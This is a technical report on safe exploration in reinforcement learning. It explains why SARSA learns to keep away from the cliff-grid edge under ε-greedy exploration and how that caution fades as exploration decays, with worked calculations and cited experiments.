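# On-policy caution and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

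## Learning by trial and error, and what safe exploration asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards it receives after each action. The rewards don't show which action was the right one, so the agent has to try different actions, including some that look worse than the one that currently looks best, because they may turn out to be better. This is called exploration. A bad trial wastes a little computing time in a simulator, but it can break something on a physical machine.

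Some learning methods account for the risks of exploration without any special instruction. SARSA, the standard example, estimates the value of an action assuming that the agent will keep making random exploratory moves afterwards. An agent that learns this way tends to avoid places where a random move would bring a large penalty. This report calls this tendency on-policy caution. Whether the caution helps an agent avoid serious harm while learning depends partly on how the method works and partly on how safe exploration is defined.

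### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

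In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to reach a charging dock. It starts in a doorway, where it can wait or step onto a stair landing, and either action gives a reward of −1. From the landing, it can go forward to the dock for a reward of +10 or sideways down the stairs for −50. Either move ends the episode, which is one run of the task.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 the 10 points at the dock are worth 9 when they come one step later. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected total of these discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

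The value of stepping onto the landing depends on the robot's policy, so the policy has to be stated. If the robot always goes forward from the landing, stepping onto it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If it goes forward nine times in ten and sideways once in ten, the landing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 on average, and stepping onto it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6.

### Exploration and three update rules

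A learning agent does not know the probabilities and rewards in advance. In the simplest case, it keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects them from experience. The action with the highest estimate in a state is the greedy action. An ε-greedy agent takes the greedy action most of the time, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so with four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes each of the other three 2.5% of the time. The robot that goes sideways one time in ten has two actions and ε = 0.2. An agent's behaviour policy is the rule it follows when acting, including the random moves.

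Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its old estimate some way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [target − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate η is the fraction of the gap that one update closes. In this formula, Q-learning and SARSA differ only in the value that the target assigns to the next state.

| Rule | Target | Target when the robot steps onto the landing |
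|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the highest Q(s′,b) over all actions b | 8 |
| SARSA | r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the next action the agent takes | 8 or −46 |
| Expected SARSA | r + γ × the average of Q(s′,b), weighted by the behaviour policy's probabilities | 2.6 |

The last column assumes that the table already holds the right values for the landing, 10 for forward and −50 for sideways. Suppose the current estimate for stepping onto the landing is 5 and η is 0.5. Q-learning uses the better of the two landing values whatever the robot does next, so the estimate rises to 6.5. Under SARSA, the estimate rises to 6.5 if the robot's next action is drawn as forward and falls to −20.5 if it is drawn as sideways. Over many visits, SARSA's targets average 2.6, which is the value of the landing route for a robot that slips one time in ten. Expected SARSA uses that average in every update, which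 moves the estimate to 3.8 and removes the noise from the draw.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual definitions: an on-policy method evaluates and improves the policy that generates its data, while an off-policy method learns about one policy from data generated by another. SARSA is on-policy, whereas Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of acting greedily while the agent explores. Expected SARSA is on-policy when it averages over the behaviour policy, but it becomes Q-learning when it averages over the greedy policy, which puts all the weight on the best action.

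Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the two updates are also identical if the agent always acts greedily and so never explores, though such an agent will not in general find the best policy. Any caution that SARSA has and Q-learning lacks must therefore come from the exploratory moves.

### The cliff grid

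The usual example of the difference is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start (S) and the goal (G) are in the two bottom corners, and the ten cells between them are a cliff (C).

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent moves up, down, left or right, and each step brings a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff brings −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge and down into the goal, which takes 13 steps. Keeping one row away from the edge takes 15 steps, and using the top row takes 17. The start borders the cliff, so a stray step to the right from there is a fall whichever route the agent follows. Elsewhere on the 15-step route, no single stray step leads into the cliff.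 This route earns two points less per episode than the shortest one, while each fall loses a hundred points plus those for the steps the agent has to repeat.

### Where the idea came from

This line of work began with two publications in 1994. John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, a single page in the proceedings of an AI conference, considered Q-learning with exploration. The averaging rule now known as Expected SARSA dates from the same work. In September of that year, Rummery and Niranjan (1994), at Cambridge, published a rule they called Modified Connectionist Q-Learning. It was later renamed SARSA, after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. They combined the rule with neural networks and trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. They recommended it because it was more robust than the standard Q-learning update, not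 because it reduced danger during exploration.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto made the cliff the standard illustration in their textbook. In the section *Q-learning*, they compare Q-learning and SARSA at ε = 0.1. Q-learning learns the values of the route along the edge and sometimes falls because of its random moves, while SARSA learns a longer, safer path and collects more reward during learning. They also give the main qualification, that both methods would end up with the optimal policy if ε were gradually reduced.

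Singh and colleagues credit John, as well as Sutton and Barto, with identifying how exploration and the best choice of action interact. They illustrate this with a robot that learns in a dangerous environment and has to explore throughout its existence. An on-policy learner, they write, will "factor in the costs of exploration" and tend to avoid regions where exploring is more dangerous. This remark helps motivate a paper whose theorems are about convergence, and it gives no bound on how often the robot gets hurt. It also assumes that the robot never stops exploring.

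### What counts as safe exploration

Safe exploration, as defined in the literature, requires more than a tendency to avoid danger. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, lists three formulations: being able to return to a safe state with high probability, achieving a minimum reward, and satisfying a side constraint. The cliff grid shows how much these formulations differ.

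Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, develop the idea of being able to return. They call a decision process ergodic if some suitable policy leads from any state to any other, and they observe that the guarantees of most exploration algorithms depend on this assumption although it rarely holds in practice. Their example is a crawling robot at an earthquake site, which must not get stuck in the rubble. The later paper of the same title, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), puts it more bluntly: most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. (The word has a stricter sense elsewhere. For *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), an ergodic Markov chain must also be aperiodic, meaning that it does not get trapped in a cycle.)

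Moldovan and Abbeel tested the idea on a grid of unknown heights, where the agent can always climb down but cannot climb up a step of more than one unit. A move counts as safe if, on the map known so far, some policy is guaranteed to bring the agent back. An explorer without this restriction got trapped in low ground, while the restricted one revealed the whole region connected to its start. By this standard, an agent on the cliff grid counts as safe however often it falls, because every fall returns it to the start and every ordinary cell remains within reach.

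A minimum reward can apply to an average or to every step. Moldovan and Abbeel require the expected reward during exploration to stay above a minimum, as for a chemical plant that must cover its expenses while experimenting with its settings. An agent can meet this requirement and still occasionally fall off the cliff. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), written with gas turbines in mind, applies the minimum to each transition. A transition is fatal if its reward is below a threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that may be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

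If the threshold is −50, for example, each fall on the cliff grid is a fatal transition. The ten cells along the edge are then critical, and so is the start, because a step to the right from there leads off the cliff. Hans and colleagues require exploration to begin in a safe state, so the standard cliff task is not safely explorable by their definition. They also state that ε-greedy exploration is not safe, because its random component always leaves some chance of a fatal transition.

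A side constraint keeps safety separate from reward. Moldovan and Abbeel suggest that experienced pilots could specify ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which a robot helicopter would still land safely. Leike and colleagues require a side constraint to hold even during learning, as in their island gridworld, where the robot must never touch the water. On the cliff grid, the agent would never be allowed to fall, even in the first episode.

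These demands can also complement each other. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover explored a 120 by 70 metre patch of Martian terrain with a crater and a hill. A version that checked for safety but not for a way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another version, which checked only for a way back, classified every state as reachable, including the crater. The method that checked for both explored over 80% of the safely reachable area.

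SARSA's update contains none of these conditions. It estimates the expected reward for an agent that makes random errors, and danger counts only as negative reward in that average. An agent that maximises this average will take a small chance of a fall if doing so saves enough steps.

### Training harm, deployment harm and the first irreversible harm

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning in terms of reasonable performance and respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two kinds of harm. Training harm is the damage done while the agent learns, such as all the falls in the first 500 episodes on the cliff grid, and deployment harm is the damage done by the policy it ends up with. A team that trains in a simulator may care only about deployment harm,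 but when a robot learns on the job, every fall during training matters too.

SARSA's better reward on the cliff reflects less harm during training. Whether its caution also reduces harm after deployment depends largely on whether the finished agent still makes random moves. If it makes none, the route along the edge is both the shortest and perfectly safe, so a detour has no safety benefit.

Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because even one occurrence may be too many. Moldovan and Abbeel accept a low probability that a robot helicopter will crash and need expensive repairs, but some outcomes damage the agent or the world beyond repair. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the danger has to experience a bad outcome before its estimates can steer it away from another, and if the harm is irreversible, it gets no second attempt. The convergence theory excludes such cases. Singh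 and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, because effective learning typically requires many visits to each. The cliff grid meets that assumption by returning the agent to the start after every fall.

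## How SARSA learns to keep away from places where a random step is costly

Once an agent has learned to navigate the cliff grid, it goes over the edge only when it takes a random step. SARSA becomes cautious if such a fall lowers the values of the steps that led up to it. The updates after a single fall show how this happens.

### One fall, followed through the updates

The ten cells above the cliff are numbered from left to right. The goal is seven steps from cell 5 along the edge, so an agent that has learned the distances but not yet the danger gives moving right from that cell a value of −7. Moving up or left adds two steps, so each of those actions has a value of −9. The agent has never moved down from cell 5, so that action still has its initial value, say −10. In cell 4, moving right has a value of −8, and moving up or left has a value of −10. The learning rate is 0.5 and the exploration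 rate is 0.1, so the agent takes each of the three non-greedy actions 2.5% of the time.

Now the agent steps from cell 4 to cell 5 and randomly picks down. It loses 100 points and lands back at the start, 13 steps from the goal. The target for going down from cell 5 is therefore −113, and the entry moves halfway there, to −61.5. The fall changes no other entry. The agent already wasn't going to step down on purpose, so the fall makes it more cautious only if it later lowers the value of moving right from cell 4. The table gives the target for that move on later visits, depending on what the agent does next in cell 5.

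| Rule | Next action right (92.5%) | Up or left (5%) | Down (2.5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| SARSA | −8 | −10 | −62.5 | −9.46 |
| Expected SARSA | −9.46 | −9.46 | −9.46 | −9.46 |

Q-learning's target uses only the highest action value in cell 5, which is still −7, so lowering the value of down doesn't change the target. However many times a Q-learning agent falls from cell 5, the falls don't lower its estimate of the step into that cell.

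With SARSA, the target depends on the draw. On most visits the agent carries on to the right, and the target is −8, as if nobody had ever fallen. The −61.5 enters the target only when the agent draws down in cell 5 again, on average once in 40 visits. SARSA also carries out the action it draws, so that visit ends in a second fall. (The first fall came too late to count. SARSA had already updated the step from cell 4 when it drew the downward move, using the old value of −10.)

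The second draw lowers the estimate for going right from cell 4 from about −8 to about −35. Going up, at −10, is now the best action, so the agent leaves the edge there. The change can then spread to the other cells without more falls. An agent that steps right from cell 3 will usually go up at cell 4, so the target for that step drops from −9 to −11, which is also the value of going up directly from cell 3. Continuing along the edge is then no better than going up, and the same happens in cell 2 and then in cell 1. Because the agent can still fall from each of these cells, leaving the edge early is better.

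An estimate of −35 greatly exaggerates the danger, because a single unlucky draw moved it halfway to −62.5. Later draws would correct it, but slowly, because the agent now goes right from cell 4 only at random. A smaller learning rate reduces these jumps.

Expected SARSA can learn to leave the edge after a single fall. On every visit, its update weights the value of going down by the known 2.5% probability of that action, whatever the agent does next. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen et al., 2009) points out that these updates have no variance in a deterministic environment such as the cliff grid, which allows a learning rate of 1. At that rate, the first fall from cell 5 would set the value of going down there to −113. On the next visit, the value of going right from cell 4 would become −10.75, which is worse than the value of going up, so the agent would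 start leaving the edge at cell 4.

### What the edge costs at ε = 0.1

An agent that follows the edge passes through ten cells, and in each it has a 0.025 probability of randomly stepping down and falling. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.776, so about 22% of passes include a fall. This first-order estimate ignores random steps up and to the left. A step to the left makes the agent repeat a dangerous cell, while a step up takes it out of danger for as long as it stays there. Including these steps gives a figure between roughly 20% and 24%, depending on whether the agent comes straight back down to the edge or continues along the row above.

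After a fall the agent restarts and may fall again, so the expected number of falls per episode is 0.224 / 0.776, or about 0.29. Each fall subtracts 100 points from the return, plus about six for the steps the agent has to repeat. On the edge route, the agent therefore loses about 31 points per episode to falls, on top of the 13 points for its steps.

The route one row higher takes two more steps. The agent falls from there only if a second stray step takes it down before it has climbed back from the first. This happens in about 0.7% of passes and lowers the average return by about 0.7 points. The agent therefore loses less than 3 points per pass to extra steps and falls on the higher route, compared with 31 on the edge. When the risk at the start and all the stray steps are included, it earns about −21 points per episode on the higher route and between −45 and −52 on the edge route.

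Even one edge cell justifies the detour, because a 2.5% chance of losing about 106 points is an expected loss of 2.7 points, more than the agent loses by taking two extra steps. At a low enough exploration rate, the edge becomes the better route again. Moving up once more, to the top row, adds another two steps and can reduce the expected loss from falls by at most 0.7 points. Random steps also waste less time in the top row, because a step down from there is progress towards the goal, but the middle row is still better by a little under one point. That margin is small enough that a SARSA agent with noisy estimates could easily settle on either row.

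### Two examples in which the better action changes

Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which the choice is very close, whereas in the cliff example it looks obvious. The process is deterministic, with two actions, l and r, and a discount factor of 0.9. Taking r from state y exposes the agent to state z, where taking r lowers the return.

| Action from state y | No exploration | Exploratory actions 50% of the time |
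|---|---|---|
| r | 75.8 | 58.6 |
| l | 74.9 | 58.8 |

(The paper's sentence on the case without exploration gives both values to r, but the 74.9 must belong to l.) Exploration lowers the value of r by 17.2 points and of l by 16.1. The difference of 1.1 slightly exceeds r's original lead of 0.9, so an on-policy learner would choose l. Random moves change the choice only if they lower the value of one action more than the other.

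A slightly larger example separates the agent's own errors from those of its surroundings. UBC's *Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021), a set of lecture slides, describes a game with six states, s0 to s5. Going left from s4 earns 10 points and sends the agent back to s0. The short way there leads up through s2, next to a wall that costs 100 points to hit. The agent can go up carefully, for a fee of one point, or use a plain upward move that slips left or right one time in ten each. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives the values that the two methods learn for the first move:

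| Learner | Going up from s0 | Going right from s0 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.95 | 13.04 |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 7.90 | 9.27 |

The SARSA agent still takes the short way past the dangerous wall when 10% of its actions are random, but it takes the longer way around when 20% are. UBC's own run of 40 million iterations with 20% random actions ends with the same difference between the two methods.

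In s2, however, Q-learning assigns a value of 26.86 to the careful move and 16.9 to the plain one. It accounts for the wall when the environment causes the slip, because that slip is a consequence of the chosen action and taking the maximum over later actions doesn't remove it. Q-learning leaves out only the agent's own random choices. If wind pushed the agent off the cliff as often as its random steps do, Q-learning would also learn to keep away from the edge.

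The slides also include a hand calculation of the first SARSA updates, starting from a table of zeros. On the first pass, only the move that earns the 10 points gains value. The move that leads to it, left from s5, gets 4.5 on the second pass, half of the discounted 9. In both methods, a gain or loss moves back one step per pass, so an agent can repeat a route many times before the value of its first move reflects what happens at the end.

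### Cliff results at a fixed exploration rate

In Sutton and Barto's textbook comparison, SARSA earned more reward per episode than Q-learning over 500 episodes at ε = 0.1. The chart of these results is well known, but the evidence behind it is thin. An earlier caption, reproduced in course slides from McGill (2026), describes the results as a single run, smoothed.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested the same task more thoroughly. They measured average reward at ε = 0.1 over a range of learning rates, using 50,000 runs of 100 episodes and ten runs of 100,000 episodes. Expected SARSA earned more than the other two methods at every learning rate. Over 100,000 episodes, ordinary SARSA came close only at a learning rate of 0.1. At high learning rates, ordinary SARSA's Q-values diverged, and its average reward was lower over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100. On-policy valuation therefore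 doesn't guarantee a good route if the estimates are too noisy.

They also found that Q-learning's best learning rate for the first 100 episodes was slightly below 1, even though its updates on this grid contain no randomness. They attribute this to Q-learning starting with routes that keep some distance from the cliff and then shortening them until they run along the edge. Each improvement in the greedy route makes the exploring agent's results worse, so learning a little more slowly helps.

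*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) repeats the comparison with different settings. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each ordinary step. A fall loses it 100 points and ends the episode, so it also misses the 50 points. At ε = 0.3, a random step down is three times as likely as in the textbook's version. Q-learning still learned to move right directly above the cliff, while SARSA kept what Jensen calls a "safe distance". In a separate test of Q-learning alone, with a learning rate of 0.05 and no discounting, Jensen ran ten simulations at each of three exploration rates (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and found that reward fell as the rate rose.

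*Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the same two routes with both learners using identical settings, and SARSA again earned more reward during training. The routes are therefore well replicated, but always on small grids where the agent loses points for a fall and can try again.

The effect also appears in a video game. *FlapAI Bird* (2020) trained agents to fly a bird through gaps between pipes. Q-learning's bird flew very close to the pipes, where one random action could end the game, while SARSA's stayed nearer the middle of the gap. Random actions at ε = 0.1 lowered Q-learning's maximum score by 987 and SARSA's by 448. The sizes of these drops are weak evidence because a maximum score can come from one lucky game, but the difference in flight paths fits the cliff results.

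An agent can also learn to avoid the edge off-policy. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) compares Q-learning and Expected SARSA with G-learning, an off-policy method, on the cliff at ε = 0.1. Expected SARSA quickly learned to avoid the cliff, and G-learning avoided it better. G-learning's early updates are based on a policy that tends to take routes far from the cliff, yet its estimates still reached the correct values faster than the other two methods' did. The caution therefore depends on which policy the updates are based on, and that need not be the behaviour policy.

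### Expected reward under a noisy policy

Rawat notes that with a fixed exploration rate, SARSA converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy rather than the optimal values. *On-Policy Learning* describes the resulting policy as "optimal, taking into account the exploration inherent in the policy". Littman's *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* (1996) describes one of John's examples, in which the agent must act at random 5% of the time and looks for the best policy under that rule.

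On-policy caution is risk-neutral, because the agent maximises expected reward given that some of its actions will be random. Unlike some of the risk-sensitive methods discussed later, it weights a rare disaster only by its probability times the size of the loss. A 2.5% chance of losing 100 points counts the same as a certain loss of 2.5 points. If the only way round the cliff took 40 extra steps, the detour would reduce the return by more than the 31 points lost to falls, and a SARSA agent with accurate values would walk along the edge and fall on about 22% of its passes.

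A SARSA agent falls less often than a Q-learning agent only because it makes most of its random picks where a single bad step does little harm. Its actions are just as random. At ε = 0.1, it picks at random on one step in ten wherever it is, and if a stray step takes it back to the edge, it steps off with the same 2.5% probability as a Q-learning agent. Because its route is longer, it even makes slightly more random picks on the way to the goal, about 1.5 in 15 steps compared with 1.3 in 13.

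## What is left of the caution when exploration decays

At ε = 0.1, an agent on the edge route loses 31 points to falls, all caused by its own random steps. Designers usually lower the exploration rate as learning goes on, so the detour prevents fewer falls but still takes two extra steps. If the rate goes to zero in the right way, a SARSA agent gives up the detour and ends with the same policy as a Q-learning agent.

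### The convergence theorem

An exploration schedule is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if the agent tries each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit takes the greedy action with probability 1. Singh and colleagues, who introduced the term, proved that if a SARSA agent follows a GLIE schedule in a finite Markov decision process, its Q-values converge to the optimal values, Q*, and its behaviour policy converges to an optimal policy, both with probability 1.

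The proof splits SARSA's target into two parts:

r + γ Q(s′,a′) = [r + γ max Q(s′,b)] + γ [Q(s′,a′) − max Q(s′,b)]

The first bracket is Q-learning's target. The remaining term is zero when the next action is greedy and negative when a random action is worse than the greedy one. In the cliff example, a random step down in cell 5 gave SARSA a target of −62.5 where Q-learning had −8, so this term was −54.5. SARSA's caution comes entirely from this term. Its average size is at most ε times the largest gap between two Q-values in the next state, so it shrinks with the exploration rate. In cell 5 it averages −1.46 at ε = 0.1 and, with the same Q-values, about −0.15 at ε = 0.01.

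For Q-learning, the largest error in the expected targets, measured against Q*, is at most γ times the largest error in the current estimates. Singh and colleagues show that the estimates still converge to Q* if the update contains an extra term that shrinks to zero. They also have to show that the Q-values stay bounded, because otherwise a rare random action could still have a large effect. To do this, they compare SARSA with two Q-learning processes that update the same entries in the same order, one using the highest next value and the other the lowest. Both processes converge, and SARSA's values stay between theirs.

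The theorem requires that the agent store its Q-values in a lookup table, that the rewards have finite variance, and that every state be reachable from every other. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct any initial error, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. A rate of 1/n at the n-th update meets both requirements, but a constant rate such as 0.5 fails the second, so many practical cliff experiments fall outside the theorem. The theorem also assumes a discount factor below 1. The cliff grid has no discounting, but with γ = 0.99 the edge is still the best route for an agent that never errs.

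The lookup table matters because most large problems need an approximation instead. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (Kim and Laber, 2026) reviews results for linear approximation, in which the agent computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of features. With this approximation, SARSA with ε-greedy exploration can switch back and forth between policies indefinitely. The convergence proofs the paper builds on require action probabilities that change smoothly with the estimates. An ε-greedy policy doesn't meet this requirement, because a tiny change in two nearly equal values can change which action is greedy.

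*Model-Free RL* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) gives a short version of the proof for ε = 1/n at the n-th visit to a state. It also shows that, for any margin λ, there is a time after which the value of the behaviour policy, random moves included, stays within λ of the optimal value. With rewards between −1 and 1, the proof requires at least 4/(λ(1 − γ)²) visits to every state and Q-value errors below λ(1 − γ)/4. In the cliff example, dividing the rewards by 100 turns the two-point difference between the routes into λ = 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the proof then requires at least two million visits to every state. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a real agent may come within λ of the optimal value much sooner. But the proof gives no estimate of how long the Q-values take to become accurate enough.

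### The rate at which the edge becomes the better route

A SARSA agent can return to the edge before its exploration rate reaches zero. The edge route has ten cells, and the agent steps down from each with probability ε/4, losing about 106 points if it falls. To first order, it loses 10 × (ε/4) × 106 = 265ε points per pass to falls on this route. On the higher route, it loses two points to extra steps and almost nothing to falls. The two routes tie when 265ε = 2, or ε ≈ 0.0075. Below that rate, a SARSA agent with accurate values walks along the edge.

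The same agent avoided the edge at ε = 0.1, and each choice maximises expected reward at its own exploration rate. At ε = 0.1 the agent would have fallen on about 22% of its passes along the edge, compared with about 1.9% at the rate where the two paths have equal expected reward. The penalty for falling is unchanged, but the random steps that cause falls have become rare.

The change begins at the goal end. An agent that finds itself in cell 9 has only one more edge cell to cross, so climbing away from the edge is worth two steps only if the risk in that single cell is high. The same first-order calculation gives a different threshold for each position:

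| Position of the agent | Edge cells still ahead | Rate below which staying on the edge is better |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 9 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Cell 8 | 2 | 0.036 |
| Cell 5 | 5 | 0.015 |
| Cell above the start | 10 | 0.0075 |

At ε = 0.03, for example, an agent that strays down into cell 9 should keep moving right, but one that strays into cell 5 should move back up. The agent's usual route changes only when ε falls below the last threshold in the table.

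At that moment the agent starts falling more often, even though it explores less. Just above the tie, on the higher route, it falls about 0.2 times per 100 episodes, nearly always from the start cell. Just below the tie, on the edge, it falls about 2.1 times per 100 episodes. The rate doesn't return to its earlier level until ε is below about 0.0007. The increase is consistent with what SARSA maximises, because the two steps saved on every pass make up for the extra falls, but for someone who cares about the falls themselves it is a tenfold increase in harm.

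A larger penalty delays the change but doesn't prevent it. With a penalty of 10,000 points for a fall, the routes would tie at ε ≈ 0.00008, and below that rate the agent would again prefer the edge. The threshold also varies between tasks. In the UBC game with the dangerous wall, it lies somewhere between 10% and 20% exploration.

### How often the agent must still try the dangerous action

The theorem requires infinitely many tries of every action, including the step off the cliff. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n at the n-th visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1, satisfies this requirement. With four actions, the agent then takes one particular non-greedy action with probability c/(4n) at that visit. Over N visits, the expected number of tries is

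(c/4) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ (c/4) × (ln N + 0.58).

For c close to 1, this gives the following numbers of random steps down from a single edge cell:

| Visits to the cell | Expected random steps down |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 |

About half of the random falls expected in the first million visits to a cell come in the first thousand. After that, the total number of visits must grow about 55-fold for each further expected fall, but the expected number of falls has no upper limit. Eleven cells border the cliff, counting the start, so a million visits to each would bring about 40 random falls. This count excludes falls that the agent chooses. For example, if its table starts with zeros, an untried step down looks better than the moves it has already tried, so the agent will choose that step at least once.

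If ε decays faster, the total can stay finite. With ε = c/n², the expected number of random steps down from a cell is at most about 0.4, however long the agent runs. But the agent will then almost certainly try the action only finitely many times, and possibly never, so the theorem no longer applies. Singh and colleagues use an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, to show that the number of tries is infinite exactly when the probabilities add up to infinity. A designer therefore cannot have both the theorem's guarantee and a finite expected number of dangerous trials in a state the agent keeps visiting.

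### Why old caution can outlast its reason

In the lecture slides *Solving MDPs & Reinforcement Learning*, Allen (2019) points out that as the exploration rate falls, Q-learning can often reach the optimal values faster than SARSA, because it doesn't have to correct the values of states whose risk it has overestimated. SARSA's low values for the edge may have been accurate when the agent learned them at a higher exploration rate. As the rate falls, they overstate the risk, and the agent has to revisit the edge to correct them.

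The earlier example shows how slow this can be. After the second fall from cell 5, the estimate for moving right from cell 4 was about −35, while moving up was worth −10. Lowering ε to 0.01 makes moving right from cell 4 the better action again, but it also means the agent rarely tries it. Even if every new target is −8, the agent needs four updates at a learning rate of 0.5 to lift the estimate above −10. On the higher route, the most direct way to get one such update is a random step down into cell 4 followed by a random step to the right. Each has a probability of 1/400, so this happens about once in 160,000 passes, and four updates take about 640,000. At ε = 0.1, four updates would take about 6,400 passes.

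Expected SARSA has a small advantage here, because it needs only one visit to lower the weight of the step down from 2.5% to 0.25%. But it too updates only the actions the agent takes.

How long the caution lasts also depends on whether the exploration rate decays with visits to each state or with elapsed time. The theorem's schedule keeps a separate visit count for each state. Suppose an agent leaves the edge after 20 visits to each cell, when its exploration rate there is about 0.05. By the same sum as before, a million passes along the higher route bring only about 3.6 random steps down into any one edge cell. The exploration rate in that cell is then still about 0.04, so the agent is right to stay away from the edge, even though the rate in the row above has dropped to one in a million.

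Many programs instead lower a single exploration rate for all states after each episode. With ε = 1/k in episode k, the rate falls past the break-even point around episode 133. An agent on the higher route typically needs two random steps in one episode to try moving right from an edge cell, which has a probability of about 1/(16k²). From episode 100 onwards, these probabilities add up to less than 0.001 for each cell, however long the run, so the agent may never test the edge again. This schedule doesn't meet the theorem's first condition, and the caution can become permanent. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) warns, in a discussion of another on-policy method, that if ε falls too fast, the agent may settle prematurely because it never evaluates some favourable states.

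Weatherwax (2005) ran Q-learning on the cliff for ten million episodes and still found odd-looking actions in cells that the agent rarely visited. He considered them harmless for that reason, but they are a problem for a SARSA agent with decaying exploration, because its rarely visited cells include the edge, where its policy has to change.

Finite-time theory only partly helps with these delays. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) proves that Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ξ² to reduce its expected error to ξ. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. The rate is the same as for Q-learning with a separate policy for gathering data, but the bound worsens more when the agent explores poorly. Because Q-learning's values don't have to follow a changing ε, the result doesn't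 measure how far SARSA's caution lags behind.

Switching exploration off all at once preserves the caution completely. Jensen notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with random moves and then evaluate them with ε = 0. A SARSA agent trained at ε = 0.1 and evaluated this way still takes 15 steps, because its values no longer change. The Q-learning agent takes 13 steps and doesn't fall either.

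### Experiments with decaying exploration

Kim and Laber tested versions of Q-learning and SARSA that automatically shrink large learning rates. On the cliff grid, they lowered ε linearly from 0.1 to 0.01 over 400 episodes, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 runs. The standard versions earned stable rewards up to a learning rate of about 1 and deteriorated sharply beyond it, while the new versions remained stable up to 2. Van Seijen and colleagues had found that ordinary SARSA did badly at high learning rates when ε stayed at 0.1. Lowering ε may explain part of the difference, since fewer random actions mean less noise in SARSA's targets, but Kim and Laber's runs were also far shorter than the longest runs in the earlier study.

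The experiment is a weak test of whether caution fades. With a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even rate is about 0.007, and the schedule stops at 0.01. A SARSA agent with accurate values would therefore keep to the higher route until the end. (The two agents also explored differently. Where the Q-learning agent took the greedy action, the SARSA agent drew from a softmax distribution, which strongly favours actions with higher values but splits its choice between nearly equal ones.)

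Kim and Laber report reward but not the number of falls, which can be roughly estimated. An agent that walked along the edge for all 400 episodes would fall from it about 60 times, compared with about once on the higher route. On either route, it would also fall about six times from the start cell. These figures assume that the agent knows its route from the first episode, so they exclude the falls that occur while it learns. They suggest that on-policy caution can prevent most of the later training falls under such a schedule, because the schedule ends before the caution is expected to fade.

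A blog post, *A Cliffhanger*, lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over 2,000 episodes for Q-learning but kept it at 0.1 for SARSA. Q-learning eventually earned more, but this comparison mixes the effect of the update rule with that of the exploration rate. At ε = 0.01, the edge route earns about −16 points per episode and the higher route about −15.5, so a SARSA agent with the same schedule should have finished slightly ahead. Both figures are well above the −21 that the higher route earns at ε = 0.1. The post doesn't count falls, though the schedule begins with entirely random actions and its author reports low rewards in that phase. Starting at such a high rate concentrates the harm in the episodes before either rule has learned anything.

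A more informative experiment would give both rules the same schedule, lower the rate well below 0.0075, and record falls and routes separately from reward. It would also vary the speed of the decay to show whether an agent stays away from the edge because that is correct or only because it has stopped trying other routes.

### Whether the fading is a defect

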